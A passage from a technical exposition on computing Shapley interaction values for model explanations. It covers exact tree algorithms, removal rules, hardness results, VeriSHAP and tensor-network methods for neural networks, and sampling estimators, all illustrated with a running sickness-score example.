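However, most of the possible interactions are close to zero, so an explanation with interactions can be both shorter and more accurate than one without. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX reached an R² of 0.71 with only 82 terms on average, while the best additive fit reached 0.59 with a score for every word. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of their full fit for reviews and captioned images.

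The important interactions also tend to overlap. Butler and colleagues listed the largest terms and found that removing one feature from a group on the list produced another group on the list more than 80% of the time. A reader could therefore start with a few important words and then look at the groups that contain them. But these are Fourier terms, as in OddSHAP, so software has to convert them into one of the indices above before they describe a joint effect. The conversion can produce more nonzero scores than there were terms.

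It is less clear whether people understand the result. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are a flat list, while SPEX produces logical combinations. The match shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that readers can follow how they combine.

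### Interactions in the model and in the world

An interaction value describes the model, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about patients. In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones. The interaction value would be the same whether this pattern reflects biology or arises because older people with high blood pressure are more likely to be receiving treatment, or because those most at risk have already died.

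Lundberg and colleagues sometimes conclude more than the calculation supports. In their kidney model, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen, a marker of poor kidney function, was also high. They took this as support for the idea that inflammation speeds up kidney decline. The interaction makes the idea worth investigating, but testing it would require evidence about what happens when inflammation changes in real patients. A factorial experiment provides such evidence because researchers set the factors themselves, whereas an explanation method uses the same arithmetic but changes only the model's input.

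The removal rule can also create an interaction that the model doesn't have. In the hospital example, the two fever records are identical and the network reads only the nurse's. With marginal removal, the discrete derivative of the two records is 1 − 1 − ½ + ½ = 0, as expected when the network ignores one of them. With conditional removal, either record alone reveals the fever, so the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + ½ = −½. The interaction is negative because the two records are redundant in the hospital's data.

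## Why tree ensembles allow exact interaction values

An algorithm can compute exact interaction indices for a tree ensemble without evaluating every coalition. A tree's value function is a sum of games, one per leaf, and each game involves only the features on the path from the root to that leaf. Because the indices are linear, adding them up over the leaves gives the exact index for the tree, and adding up over the trees gives it for the ensemble.

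### Adding up the leaves

Two small trees can compute the sickness score of the running example. One tests for fever and then for cough, and its four leaves hold the values 2, 5, 5 and 0. The other tests only whether the person is over 60 and adds the point for age.

The patient has both symptoms and the reference patient has neither, so keeping fever sends the input down the "fever" branch and removing it sends the input down the other. A coalition must keep fever and remove cough to reach the leaf for fever alone. In this tree, also keeping age or the record number does not change which leaf it reaches.

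The discrete derivative of fever and cough is v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither), and each of its four terms comes from a different leaf:

| Leaf | Must keep | Must remove | Value | Sign | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | Fever, cough | – | 2 | + | 2 |
| Fever only | Fever | Cough | 5 | − | −5 |
| Cough only | Cough | Fever | 5 | − | −5 |
| Neither symptom | – | Fever, cough | 0 | + | 0 |
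| Total | | | | | −8 |

The sign is negative when the leaf requires removing an odd number of the pair's features. The calculation gives the same −8 as the definition without listing the coalitions of age and the record number.

Fever and age don't share a path in either tree, so no leaf depends on both and their interaction is exactly 0. Thies and colleagues point out that this rules out most groups of features in advance. A tree of depth six has at most 64 leaves, and each path contains at most 15 pairs of features, so at most 960 of the kidney dataset's 55,278 pairs can have a nonzero interaction in that tree.

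Tests on numbers, such as "over 60?", work the same way. If the patient and the reference patient fall on different sides of the threshold, a coalition must keep age to reach a leaf on the patient's side and remove it to reach a leaf on the reference patient's side. If they fall on the same side, keeping or removing age does not change the test's result, and no coalition can reach a leaf on the other side. With many background rows, the algorithm repeats the calculation for each row and averages the results.

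### Tree SHAP

The original Tree SHAP algorithm uses a rule called *path-dependent removal*, which doesn't need background rows. When a test involves a removed feature, the algorithm follows both branches and averages their results, weighted by the share of training rows that took each branch. Trained trees usually store the row counts needed to compute these weights.

Suppose the four symptom combinations were equally common in the training data. Removing both symptoms gives the average of all four leaves, which is 3. Keeping only fever or only cough gives the average of 5 and 2, which is 3.5. Keeping both gives 2.

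Lundberg and colleagues first describe a slow version, which walks through the trees separately for every coalition and puts the results into the Shapley formula. For T trees with L leaves each and M features, its running time is O(TLM2ᴹ).

The fast version sends all coalitions down the tree together and records what share of them reaches each leaf. One total per leaf is not enough, because the Shapley formula gives coalitions of different sizes different weights. The algorithm therefore keeps a separate share for each size and updates the list with two operations:

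- *EXTEND* adds a feature to the list when the path reaches a test on it. Each coalition on the list splits into one that removes the feature and one that keeps it. The first stays the same size and passes on only the branch's share of training rows. The second grows by one and passes on everything if the patient takes this branch, and nothing otherwise.
- *UNWIND* takes a feature off the list again. At a leaf, the algorithm unwinds each path feature in turn to find that feature's credit. It also unwinds a feature when the path tests it a second time, so that the feature counts only once.

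At the leaf for both symptoms, unwinding fever leaves two coalitions, the empty one and {cough}. The empty coalition has a share of ½ because half of the training rows had a cough, and {cough} has a share of 1. The Shapley formula weights these two sizes equally, so the average share is ¾. Adding fever raises fever's own share from ½ to 1, a gain of ½. The leaf's value is 2, so it contributes ¾ × ½ × 2 = 0.75 to fever's credit. The leaves for fever only, cough only and neither contribute 0.625, −1.875 and 0, so the SHAP value of fever is −0.5. The definition gives the same result: ½ × (3.5 − 3) + ½ × (2 − 3.5) = −0.5. Fever's credit was 1 in the original example because the comparison was with a healthy patient, whereas here it is with the average training patient.

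If D is the depth of the deepest tree, each operation takes at most about D steps. The algorithm performs up to D unwindings at each leaf, so the total time is O(TLD²). For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves each, a depth of 6 and 30 features, the formulas give roughly 2,000 trillion steps for the slow version and 2.3 million for the fast one. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast version against the slow one on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

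### From single features to pairs

Tree SHAP computes a pair's interaction as the change in one feature's SHAP value when the other goes from always absent to always present. If the other feature is cough, Tree SHAP fixes it as present by following only the patient's branch at every test for cough, and as absent by following both branches with their usual weights.

In the path-dependent example, fever's credit is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5 with cough present and 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 with cough absent. The interaction is the difference, −1.5 − 0.5 = −2, which the matrix splits evenly between the pair's two cells, with −1 in each.

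Each run gives the values for all the other features at once, so the whole matrix takes two runs per feature, or 60 runs for 30 features. The running time rises to O(TMLD²), which is M times that of computing SHAP values alone but still polynomial.

### The comparison that favoured trees

In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues compared Tree SHAP with the model-agnostic estimators then available, Kernel SHAP and a form of Shapley sampling. They ran the comparison on a tree ensemble that used 333 features to predict whether patients with chronic kidney disease would progress to end-stage disease within four years. The dataset covered 3,939 patients and 10,745 visits.

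An estimate counted as low-variance if its standard deviation over repeated runs was below 1% of the tenth-largest feature effect. Reaching this standard by sampling for all the kidney experiments in the paper would have taken almost 2 CPU days for SHAP values and over 3 CPU years for interaction values. Tree SHAP needed no sampling, so its results had no sampling error.

These figures explain why interaction values became a feature of the tree explainer, but they don't show that the values are impractical to compute for other models. The figures cover many predictions, and Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that model-agnostic methods are often practical for individual predictions. A thousand processor cores could also do 3 CPU years of work in about 26 hours. The interaction figure is more than 500 times the figure for SHAP values, roughly the increase expected from two runs for each of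 333 features, one with the feature fixed as present and one with it fixed as absent. An estimator that uses the same sampled coalitions for every pair avoids this increase.

Lundberg and colleagues also had a practical reason to focus on trees. Gradient boosted trees predicted more accurately than neural networks on all three of their medical datasets, so a method for explaining tree models covered the models they would have chosen anyway.

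### Faster algorithms and larger groups

The 2019 method for pairs does unnecessary work because it fixes all M features in turn, even at leaves whose paths contain only a few of them. *GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) splits each tree into its paths and fixes only the features on each path. This reduces the running time from O(TLD²M) to O(TLD³), which helps when a dataset has more features than the trees have levels.

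Graphics processors can also handle many separate paths at once. The largest gain was on an ensemble of 10,000 trees that classified 784-pixel pictures of clothing. Computing interaction values for 200 pictures took six hours on 40 processor cores and one minute on a single graphics processor, a 340-fold speedup. Part of the speedup came from the better algorithm, which Mitchell and colleagues thought might also work on ordinary processors. The gains were much smaller for models with few features.

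*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli et al., 2024) extends the path-dependent method to groups of features of any size. Its algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, goes through each tree once and stores the shares of coalitions as polynomial coefficients. Larger groups still require a lot of computation because there are so many of them. With 30 features, pairs take up to 29 times as much computation as SHAP values, triples up to 406 times and groups of four up to 3,654 times.

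For one applicant in a German credit dataset with 20 features, Muschalik and colleagues computed all interactions of up to seven features. The effects faded for interactions of five features and almost disappeared for those of six and seven. For another prediction on the same dataset, the amount of credit had a strong effect only when combined with the instalment rate and the length of the loan. TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times as fast as a naive calculation on this dataset, but no faster on a housing dataset with eight features, where listing all 256 coalitions already takes little computation.

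*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the lists of coalition sizes with a probability p. Each feature outside the group joins the coalition independently with probability p. A leaf's expected contribution is then a product with one factor per path feature, and averaging this product over all p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley interaction index. For fever at the leaf for both symptoms, the product is ½ × (1 + p), which averages to the 0.75 found above.

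This product is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the exact average. Eight points give exact values for pairs if no path contains more than 17 different features. In tests on longer paths, with up to 48 different features, the error was negligible.

With eight points, computing pairwise values on an ordinary processor was 4 to 58 times as fast as with the earlier implementation in XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. On graphics processors, GPUTreeShap was still faster than the new method for 3 of the 11 models with results for both. XGBoost's developers merged the new code for ordinary processors for the release after version 3.2.0, and the SHAP library automatically uses XGBoost's code when it explains XGBoost models with path-dependent removal.

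### One formula for many indices

All three methods use path-dependent removal. Zern, Broelemann and Kasneci published a method in 2023 for computing Shapley interactions using comparisons with background rows, and Thies and colleagues extended it in 2026 to a wide class of indices. They needed it for trees that stand in for other models, but it works equally well when the tree is the model being explained.

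Their formula uses the leaf conditions from the start of this section. Take a leaf with value c whose path requires every member of group G to be either kept or removed. Let a be the number of other features that the leaf requires the coalition to keep, and b the number that it requires the coalition to remove. For the Shapley interaction index, the leaf's contribution simplifies to

± c × a! b! / (a + b + 1)!

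The sign is negative if the leaf requires an odd number of G's members to be removed. The fraction is the probability that the leaf contributes when G is treated as a single player and placed in random order with the a + b other features. The leaf contributes only if all a features come before G and all b come after it, which happens in a! b! of the (a + b + 1)! possible orders.

For another index, only the fraction changes. The Banzhaf interaction index uses (½)^(a + b), because each of the other features is kept half of the time. To see the effect, take the sensitive alarm from the previous section, which outputs 1 if at least two of three warning signs are present. A tree can test sign A first, then B, and then C if the answer is still open. Three of its leaves have the value 1, and they contribute to the interaction of A and B as follows:

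| Leaf condition | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep A and C, remove B | −½ | −½ | −⅓ |
| Keep B and C, remove A | −½ | −½ | −⅓ |
| Total | 0 | 0 | ⅓ |

The totals over the three leaves match the values from the definitions, even though the first leaf's condition omits C. It omits C because two signs already determine the output.

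Computing one interaction takes a single pass through the trees, so the time grows with the number of nodes rather than exponentially with their depth. The method supports ten indices, including all five from the previous section, while earlier algorithms for this kind of removal supported at most four.

### What "exact" covers

An exact method computes values without sampling coalitions, but those values are exact only for the chosen value function. The two versions of Tree SHAP use different value functions. Interventional Tree SHAP uses marginal removal with a set of background rows, while the original version uses path-dependent removal.

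Suppose the training data contained 100 patients. Forty had both symptoms, 40 had neither, 10 had only a fever and 10 had only a cough, so the average score was 1.8. The table shows explanations of the score of 2 for a patient with both symptoms. The trees in the first two rows have the same four leaves and give the same output for every patient, but test the symptoms in a different order.

| Removal rule | Fever | Cough | Interaction |
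|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, fever tested first | −0.35 | 0.55 | −2.3 |
| Path-dependent, cough tested first | 0.55 | −0.35 | −2.3 |
| Marginal (interventional) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3.2 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

All four rows are exact. The tree that tests fever first treats the two symptoms differently. Keeping only fever leads to the fever branch, where 40 of the 50 training patients also had a cough, so v = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, which is the conditional average. Keeping only cough requires first averaging over the two fever branches, which are equally common, so v = ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5, which is the marginal average. Testing cough first swaps the two values.

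The marginal interaction follows from the leaf calculation. Each of the 40 background patients with neither symptom gives an interaction of −8. The others share at least one symptom with the patient, so that symptom makes no difference and the interaction is 0. The average over all background patients is −3.2.

Lundberg and colleagues intended path-dependent removal as an estimate of conditional removal, and Sarpong and Commey still describe it as an empirical conditional expectation. But *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that it can differ from both conditional and marginal removal, however large the training set is. The paper gives two trees that compute the same function, but for which path-dependent removal ranks the features differently on a sizeable share of inputs. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions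 using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) proves that the sign of a feature's credit can change too, as it does in the table. If the features are independent, path-dependent and marginal removal agree.

Interventional Tree SHAP's results depend only on the model's outputs and the background rows, so the order of the tests does not affect them. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, path-dependent removal is still the most widely used version, mainly because it is fast. The interventional version takes O(TRL) time to compute SHAP values with R background rows, so doubling the number of rows doubles the time.

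The SHAP library's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. By default, the library uses interventional removal if the user supplies background data and path-dependent removal if not, so adding or omitting that one argument can change the explanation.

The background rows are usually a sample, so the result is exact for those rows but only estimates the value for the whole population. The mean squared error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the number of rows. Filom and colleagues avoided this limitation for CatBoost, a library whose trees use the same test at every node on a level. Their method calculates the SHAP values for every leaf in advance from the counts of the full training set, then looks them up for each new prediction.

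Rounding errors can also matter in very deep trees. When Wettenstein and colleagues trained increasingly deep trees on the clothing pictures, their own method remained accurate, but the older Tree SHAP algorithm became unstable beyond a depth of 32, and its credits no longer added up to the model's output.

Finally, leaf contributions add up only on the scale where the model sums its trees, which is usually the log-odds for boosted tree classifiers. Converting log-odds to a probability is nonlinear, so the probability is not a sum over leaves. Lundberg and colleagues found no simple way to adjust SHAP values exactly for such a conversion, so they apply an approximation to each background row. The resulting values add up to the probability but are not its exact Shapley values.

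## What stands in the way of exact values for neural networks

The speed of the tree algorithms invites a pessimistic argument about neural networks:

1. A network's predictions often depend on interactions between features.
2. Exact interaction values are practical only for tree ensembles.
3. Estimates of a network's interaction values are too costly or too noisy to use.
4. So explanations of networks have to stop at one score per feature.

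The tests on film reviews and question answering support the first premise, at least for text. The third premise depends on how well sampling works. The second could be true because interaction values are undefined for a neural network, because they take too long to compute, or because common software leaves them out. Someone could add the missing function to the software, but exact values would be impossible if they were undefined.

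### The running example as a network

Let F, C and A be 1 if the patient has a fever, has a cough or is over 60, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute the sickness score with one ReLU (rectified linear unit), a common kind of hidden unit that outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise:

score = 5(F + C) − 8 max(0, F + C − 1) + A

With one symptom, the unit receives 0 and stays off, so the symptoms score 5. With both, it receives 1 and subtracts 8 from 10, so the symptoms score 2. The healthy 30-year-old has F = C = A = 0, so removing a feature means setting it to 0. The network therefore gives the same value as the trees for all 16 coalitions.

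Everything that depends only on the game is the same too, including the interaction of −8 between fever and cough. In the network, the −8 comes from the hidden unit, because the rest of the formula is a sum and cancels out of the discrete derivative. The two models would give different predictions for a patient with half a fever, but this doesn't affect the game, because each coalition either includes fever or leaves it out.

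Interaction values thus mean the same for a network as for a tree, and any barrier must lie in the computation.

### Why hidden units are harder than leaves

Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the few features tested along the path to it, so the tree algorithms can ignore the rest for that leaf. A hidden unit adds up all its inputs, and whether it switches on depends on the total.

Suppose four findings in a patient's record are worth 3, 5, 9 and 1 points, and a network raises an alarm if the total reaches 13. Two ReLUs are enough, because max(0, total − 12) − max(0, total − 13) is 1 when the total is 13 or more and 0 when it is 12 or less. The patient has all four findings and the reference patient has none.

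The one-point finding changes the output only if it joins a coalition worth exactly 12 points. The only such coalition contains the findings worth 3 and 9. Its weight in the Shapley formula is 1/12, so the SHAP value is 1/12. If the alarm went off at 12 points, the coalition would have to be worth exactly 11, which no combination of 3, 5 and 9 gives, so the SHAP value would be 0.

To compute this SHAP value, an algorithm has to count the groups of other findings whose points add up to a given total. Three other findings form eight groups, but 59 form 2⁵⁹. When the point values are long and irregular, every known algorithm takes exponential time in some cases.

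### What the hardness results prove

Such counting problems belong to a class called #P (pronounced "sharp P"). They involve counting the solutions to a problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check, whereas the better-known class NP covers deciding whether any solution exists. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in #P. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for a #P-hard problem would also prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

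Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, computing a model's SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing its average output. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. They also showed how to recover the SHAP values from average outputs under several slightly altered distributions of the features.

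The average output of a sum of trees is easy to compute, because it is the sum of each leaf's value times the probability of reaching that leaf. Computing the average output of a logistic regression that outputs a probability is #P-hard, even if every feature is a fair coin flip. A single sigmoid unit is a logistic regression, so the problem is at least as hard for networks with sigmoid units. On the log-odds scale, the same logistic regression is linear, and its SHAP values are easy to compute.

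This proof leaves a gap because Kernel SHAP normally averages over perhaps 100 background rows, which takes only 100 model calls per coalition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) closed the gap by using weighted votes like the alarm above to show that SHAP values are hard for sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks even with a single reference input. Using more background rows cannot make the general problem easier.

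The table combines results from both papers. "Fast" means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and "hard" means that none does unless P = NP.

| Model | Baseline removal | Marginal removal, background rows | Conditional removal, data rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Sum of trees | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Majority vote of trees | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Sigmoid network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

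The second premise therefore does not hold for all tree ensembles. If a forest outputs only the class that most of its trees vote for, its output is not a sum over leaves. Marzouk and colleagues encoded a logical formula in such a forest, using one tree per condition and adding enough trees that always vote no that the forest votes yes only if every other tree does. Computing one SHAP value would then show whether any input satisfies all the conditions, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

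Conditional removal is computationally hard even for a model that copies one column of the data, because v(S) depends on which rows match the kept values, and those rows change with the coalition. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that the original Tree SHAP cannot be repaired to compute these conditional values exactly in polynomial time. Tree SHAP is fast because it uses path-dependent removal, which defines a different game.

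All these results are for SHAP values of single features, but interaction values are about equally hard to compute. Tree SHAP finds a pair's interaction by taking the difference between two SHAP values, so any algorithm for SHAP values also gives interactions with twice the computation.

A fast algorithm for interactions would also give the alarm's SHAP values. If we add a fifth finding worth 100 points and raise the threshold to 113, the alarm can never go off without the new finding and works as before with it. The interaction between the new finding and the one-point finding is then 1/12, which was the one-point finding's SHAP value in the original alarm. Users of Kernel SHAP already accept estimates of a network's single-feature scores, which are hard to compute exactly, so the same difficulty is no reason to reject pair scores.

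SHAP values can be hard even to estimate. In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) studied rules such as "fever and cough, or cough and over 60". They proved, under standard assumptions, that no fast randomised algorithm can guarantee a small relative error in the SHAP values of all such rules, even if each alternative names at most two features. They also proved that no fast algorithm can always determine which of two features has the larger SHAP value.

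Relative error is a strict standard, since an estimate of a SHAP value of 0.0001 would have to be within a few per cent of that value. Absolute error is much easier to control. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, averaging a feature's contribution over about 74,000 random orderings of the features gives an estimate within 0.01 of the exact value with 95% probability, however many features there are.

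A hardness result also means only that no fast algorithm handles every model in a family, including the worst ones. It doesn't determine how long the computation takes for a particular network. If the findings in the alarm are worth small whole numbers of points, a program can add them one at a time and count how many coalitions of each size reach each total, which takes polynomial time. A trained network may be closer to this case than to the worst case.

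### Networks with few features

With few enough features, a program can evaluate any model on every coalition of features. The SHAP library's exact explainer does this. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed it in *Verified SHAP* on small networks with 100 background rows. On a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, the explainer took 4 seconds for 16 features and 9 seconds for 20, but ran out of memory for 22.

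The second run made more than 11 million model calls per second, while the earlier estimate of 3.4 years for 30 features assumed a thousand per second. At the faster rate, a program that worked through the coalitions in batches to save memory would finish 30 features in under three hours, but 40 features would take months. The network had only eight hidden units, and a larger one would be slower.

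Once a program has stored the value of every coalition, it can compute any interaction index without further model calls. The second premise is false for networks of this size.

The SHAP library can compute exact pairwise interactions for neural networks with few features, but this is easy to miss because the function named for interaction values belongs to the tree explainer. According to SHAP's documentation, that explainer supports XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, PySpark and most of scikit-learn's tree models. The library's exact explainer accepts any model and has an option for pairwise interactions. Its default limit of 100,000 evaluations allows up to 16 features.

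A separate Python library, shapiq, focuses on interactions. It includes the tree algorithm and the extension of Kernel SHAP by Muschalik and Fumagalli, who are among its developers. For any model, it can compute interactions exactly by enumeration or estimate them from samples. It supports several indices, including k-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. Interactions for networks can therefore be computed even when a particular explainer has no function for them.

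### VeriSHAP: exact bounds without every coalition

VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, can compute exact SHAP values for some networks that are too large to enumerate. It uses methods from neural network verification, a field that develops software to prove statements about networks, such as that no small change to an image can change the label the network gives it. The software takes a range of values for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain the output.

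To explain one feature, VeriSHAP repeats three steps:

1. *Split the coalitions.* All coalitions of the other features start in one group. Each split divides a group into the coalitions that keep a certain feature and those that remove it.
2. *Bound the contribution.* For each group, verification software computes a lower and an upper bound on the change in output when the explained feature joins.
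3. *Add the weighted bounds.* VeriSHAP multiplies each group's bounds by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula. The sums are guaranteed bounds on the SHAP value.

In the ReLU version of the running example, the software treats cough as a number c that can take any value from 0 to 1. When fever joins, age cancels out and the output changes by 5 − 8c. The first bounds on fever's SHAP value are therefore −3 and 5.

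VeriSHAP then splits on cough, replacing the eight coalitions with two groups. Fever's contribution is exactly −3 in the group that keeps cough and exactly 5 in the group that removes cough. Each group has weight ½, so fever's SHAP value is ½ × (−3) + ½ × 5 = 1.

This resembles the tree calculation because a group, like a leaf, requires some features to be kept and others removed. If a group keeps *a* features and removes *b*, its weight is *a*! *b*! / (*a* + *b* + 1)!, the same fraction as for a leaf. A trained tree already has its leaves, but VeriSHAP has to find suitable groups for the network by splitting.

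A poor choice of splits can waste a lot of time. For example, splitting on age first would leave the bounds for fever at −3 and 5 in both groups. VeriSHAP therefore splits on the feature that could affect the contribution most, judging by bounds on the gradient. On two of the six datasets tested, splitting in a fixed order did not get within 10% of the network's output in 400 seconds. Splitting by the gradient rule did so in 87 and 13 seconds.

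The next table shows median times over ten predictions per dataset, with marginal removal and 100 background rows. "Within 10%" means the midpoint of the bounds is off by at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means the method ran out of memory or took more than ten minutes.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
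| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

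VeriSHAP also failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets, which had 28, 56 and 58 features. The number of features is thus a poor guide to running time. The width of the first bounds is a better guide, so a user can tell early whether a run is likely to succeed.

The networks in the table were small, with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 units each. Size alone may not be the obstacle, because on the mushroom data the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, up to a network with 32,768 hidden units. Boetius and colleagues think that most of these networks, regardless of size, had learned nearly the same decision boundary. The type of unit made a larger difference. Computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLUs and 670 seconds with smooth tanh units, which have no linear pieces to use in the bounds.

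For a network that classifies handwritten digits, VeriSHAP divided one image into 64 patches, which have more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, and found the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. The network's output was constant across many of the coalitions. The baseline probably helped, because removed patches became black and much of the image was already black.

Exact values for networks also allow a stricter test of the sampling methods. On networks with up to 25 features, Leverage SHAP was again more accurate than Kernel SHAP. The accuracy of Regression MSR varied widely across datasets, which tests on large tree ensembles had not shown.

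VeriSHAP bounds SHAP values, but Boetius and colleagues leave interactions to future work. In principle, two runs would be enough to bound the interaction between two features, one with the second feature always present and one with it always absent. If the runs stopped early, the uncertainty in the two results would add up, so each run would need tighter bounds than a run for a single feature's SHAP value.

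### Networks with a convenient structure

Like trees, some neural networks allow exact interaction values because their output is a sum of parts that each depend on few features. Graph neural networks, which process objects such as molecules, are one example. In each layer, an atom receives information only from its direct neighbours, so after two layers its result depends only on atoms within two bonds of it.

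If the prediction is the sum or average of the atoms' results, the game splits into one small game per atom. A molecule of 30 atoms with at most eight in each neighbourhood then requires at most 30 × 256 = 7,680 small evaluations, instead of an evaluation for each of about a billion coalitions. Muschalik and colleagues published such an exact method in 2025, for interactions of any order. It loses its advantage if the network has many layers, the graph is densely connected or the last step combines the atoms' results nonlinearly.

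Designers can also build the restriction into a network for tabular data. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich, 2025) describes a model in which a small shared network processes two features at a time, and the prediction depends on a weighted sum of the results. In the discrete derivative for two features, every term cancels except the one for that pair. The pair's exact interaction value therefore takes only four evaluations of the small network per background row.

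SHAP values also take little computation when no interaction involves more than two features, because averaging the credits from any one order of adding the features and its reverse gives the exact values. In the running example, the order fever, cough, age, record number gives credits of 5, −3, 1 and 0. The reverse order gives fever −3, cough 5, age 1 and the record number 0. The averages are the exact SHAP values. For nine features, the two orders require evaluating 18 coalitions instead of 512.

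Richman and colleagues tested their network on French motor insurance data, where it predicted how often customers make claims from nine features. The average of ten such networks had a test loss of 23.67, compared with 23.71 for the best rival, a transformer-based model, 23.78 for ordinary networks and 23.96 for an additive model without interactions. Restricting the network to interactions between pairs of features therefore did not reduce its accuracy on this dataset. The exact values apply to the logarithm of the claim rate, before the final exponential function makes all the features interact.

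A network can also include larger groups. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add up separate terms, each for a chosen group of features. Because Shapley values are linear, a program can treat each term as its own small game and add the results. With 30 features and a term for every group of three, there are 4,060 games of eight coalitions each, or 32,480 evaluations per background row. In the paper's experiments, models with such terms were much more accurate than purely additive networks.

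The same structure helps less with other kinds of explanation. Refaeli and colleagues looked for the smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. For purely additive networks, the number of verification queries grows in proportion to the number of features. If the terms contain interactions among even a small fixed number of features, the search can take exponentially many queries. Shapley values avoid this difficulty because they are averages, so a program can compute them term by term, whereas a guarantee has to hold for all the overlapping terms at once.

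Another option is to use a binarized network, in which weights and unit outputs take only two values. Arenas and colleagues describe a class of logical circuits for which SHAP values are fast to compute if the features are independent. In these circuits, the inputs of an "and" gate share no features, so their probabilities multiply, and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together, so their probabilities add. Arenas and colleagues report that Bertossi and Leon (2023) converted binarized networks into such circuits and computed SHAP values from them.

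The conversion cannot always be fast, because the general problem is hard. According to *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025), SHAP values for binarized networks can be computed efficiently if the network's width and sparsity are both fixed, but not if only the number of layers is limited.

All these designs have to be in place before training, so they can't help explain an ordinary network that already exists. To explain such a network, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, fit a second model, called a tensor network, to it and explain that instead. A tensor network stores a huge table of coefficients, potentially one for every group of features, as a combination of many small tables. Its output is multilinear, meaning it is a sum of products, none of which contains the same feature twice.

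For the running example, the multilinear form is 5F + 5C − 8FC + A. It agrees with the ReLU network on every coalition, but not always when features take fractional values. For a patient under 60 with F = C = ½, the multilinear form gives 3, the average of the four symptom scores 0, 5, 5 and 2, while the ReLU network gives 5. A multilinear model can therefore summarise many coalitions in a single call with partly present features, but an ordinary network can't.

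Heidari and colleagues' method, TN-SHAP, makes such calls at several strengths and solves a small system of equations to separate the coalitions by size. With 30 features, computing the interaction between one pair of features takes 116 calls to the tensor network. At comparable accuracy, TN-SHAP was 25 to 1,000 times as fast as the extension of Kernel SHAP to interactions. One fitted model can also be reused for a group of similar inputs.

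The results are exact for the tensor network but approximate for the neural network it imitates. If the two differ by at most ε on every coalition, a SHAP value is off by at most 2ε and a pair's interaction by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.5, an interaction of −8 could come out between −10 and −6. Finding ε directly would mean comparing the two networks on all 2ⁿ coalitions, so users normally have to judge the fit from a sample.

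## Estimating a network's interactions from samples

The third premise of the pessimistic argument was that estimates of a network's interaction values cost too much or contain too much noise. The number of unknowns makes this sound plausible:

| Features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 14 text tokens | 91 | 364 |
| 16 image patches | 120 | 560 |
| 30 clinical features | 435 | 4,060 |
| 196 image patches | 19,110 | 1,235,780 |

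But the amount of computation depends on the number of model calls, which need not grow with the number of pairs. The definition of every pair's interaction includes every coalition's value, so one evaluation can improve all 19,110 estimates. Estimators differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

### What one evaluation contributes

Permutation sampling extends Shapley sampling to pairs. It draws a random order of the features and updates only the adjacent pairs. If cough directly follows fever, the features before them form a coalition S, and four evaluations give the pair's discrete derivative at S. An order of 14 tokens has 13 adjacent pairs, so it updates 13 of the 91 interactions for about 26 new evaluations. With 196 patches, updating each pair once on average takes about 38,000 evaluations, and a single discrete derivative is a poor estimate of the average over all coalitions.

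To avoid this waste, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), in *SHAP-IQ*, rearranged the formula for the interaction index so that each coalition T has its own term:

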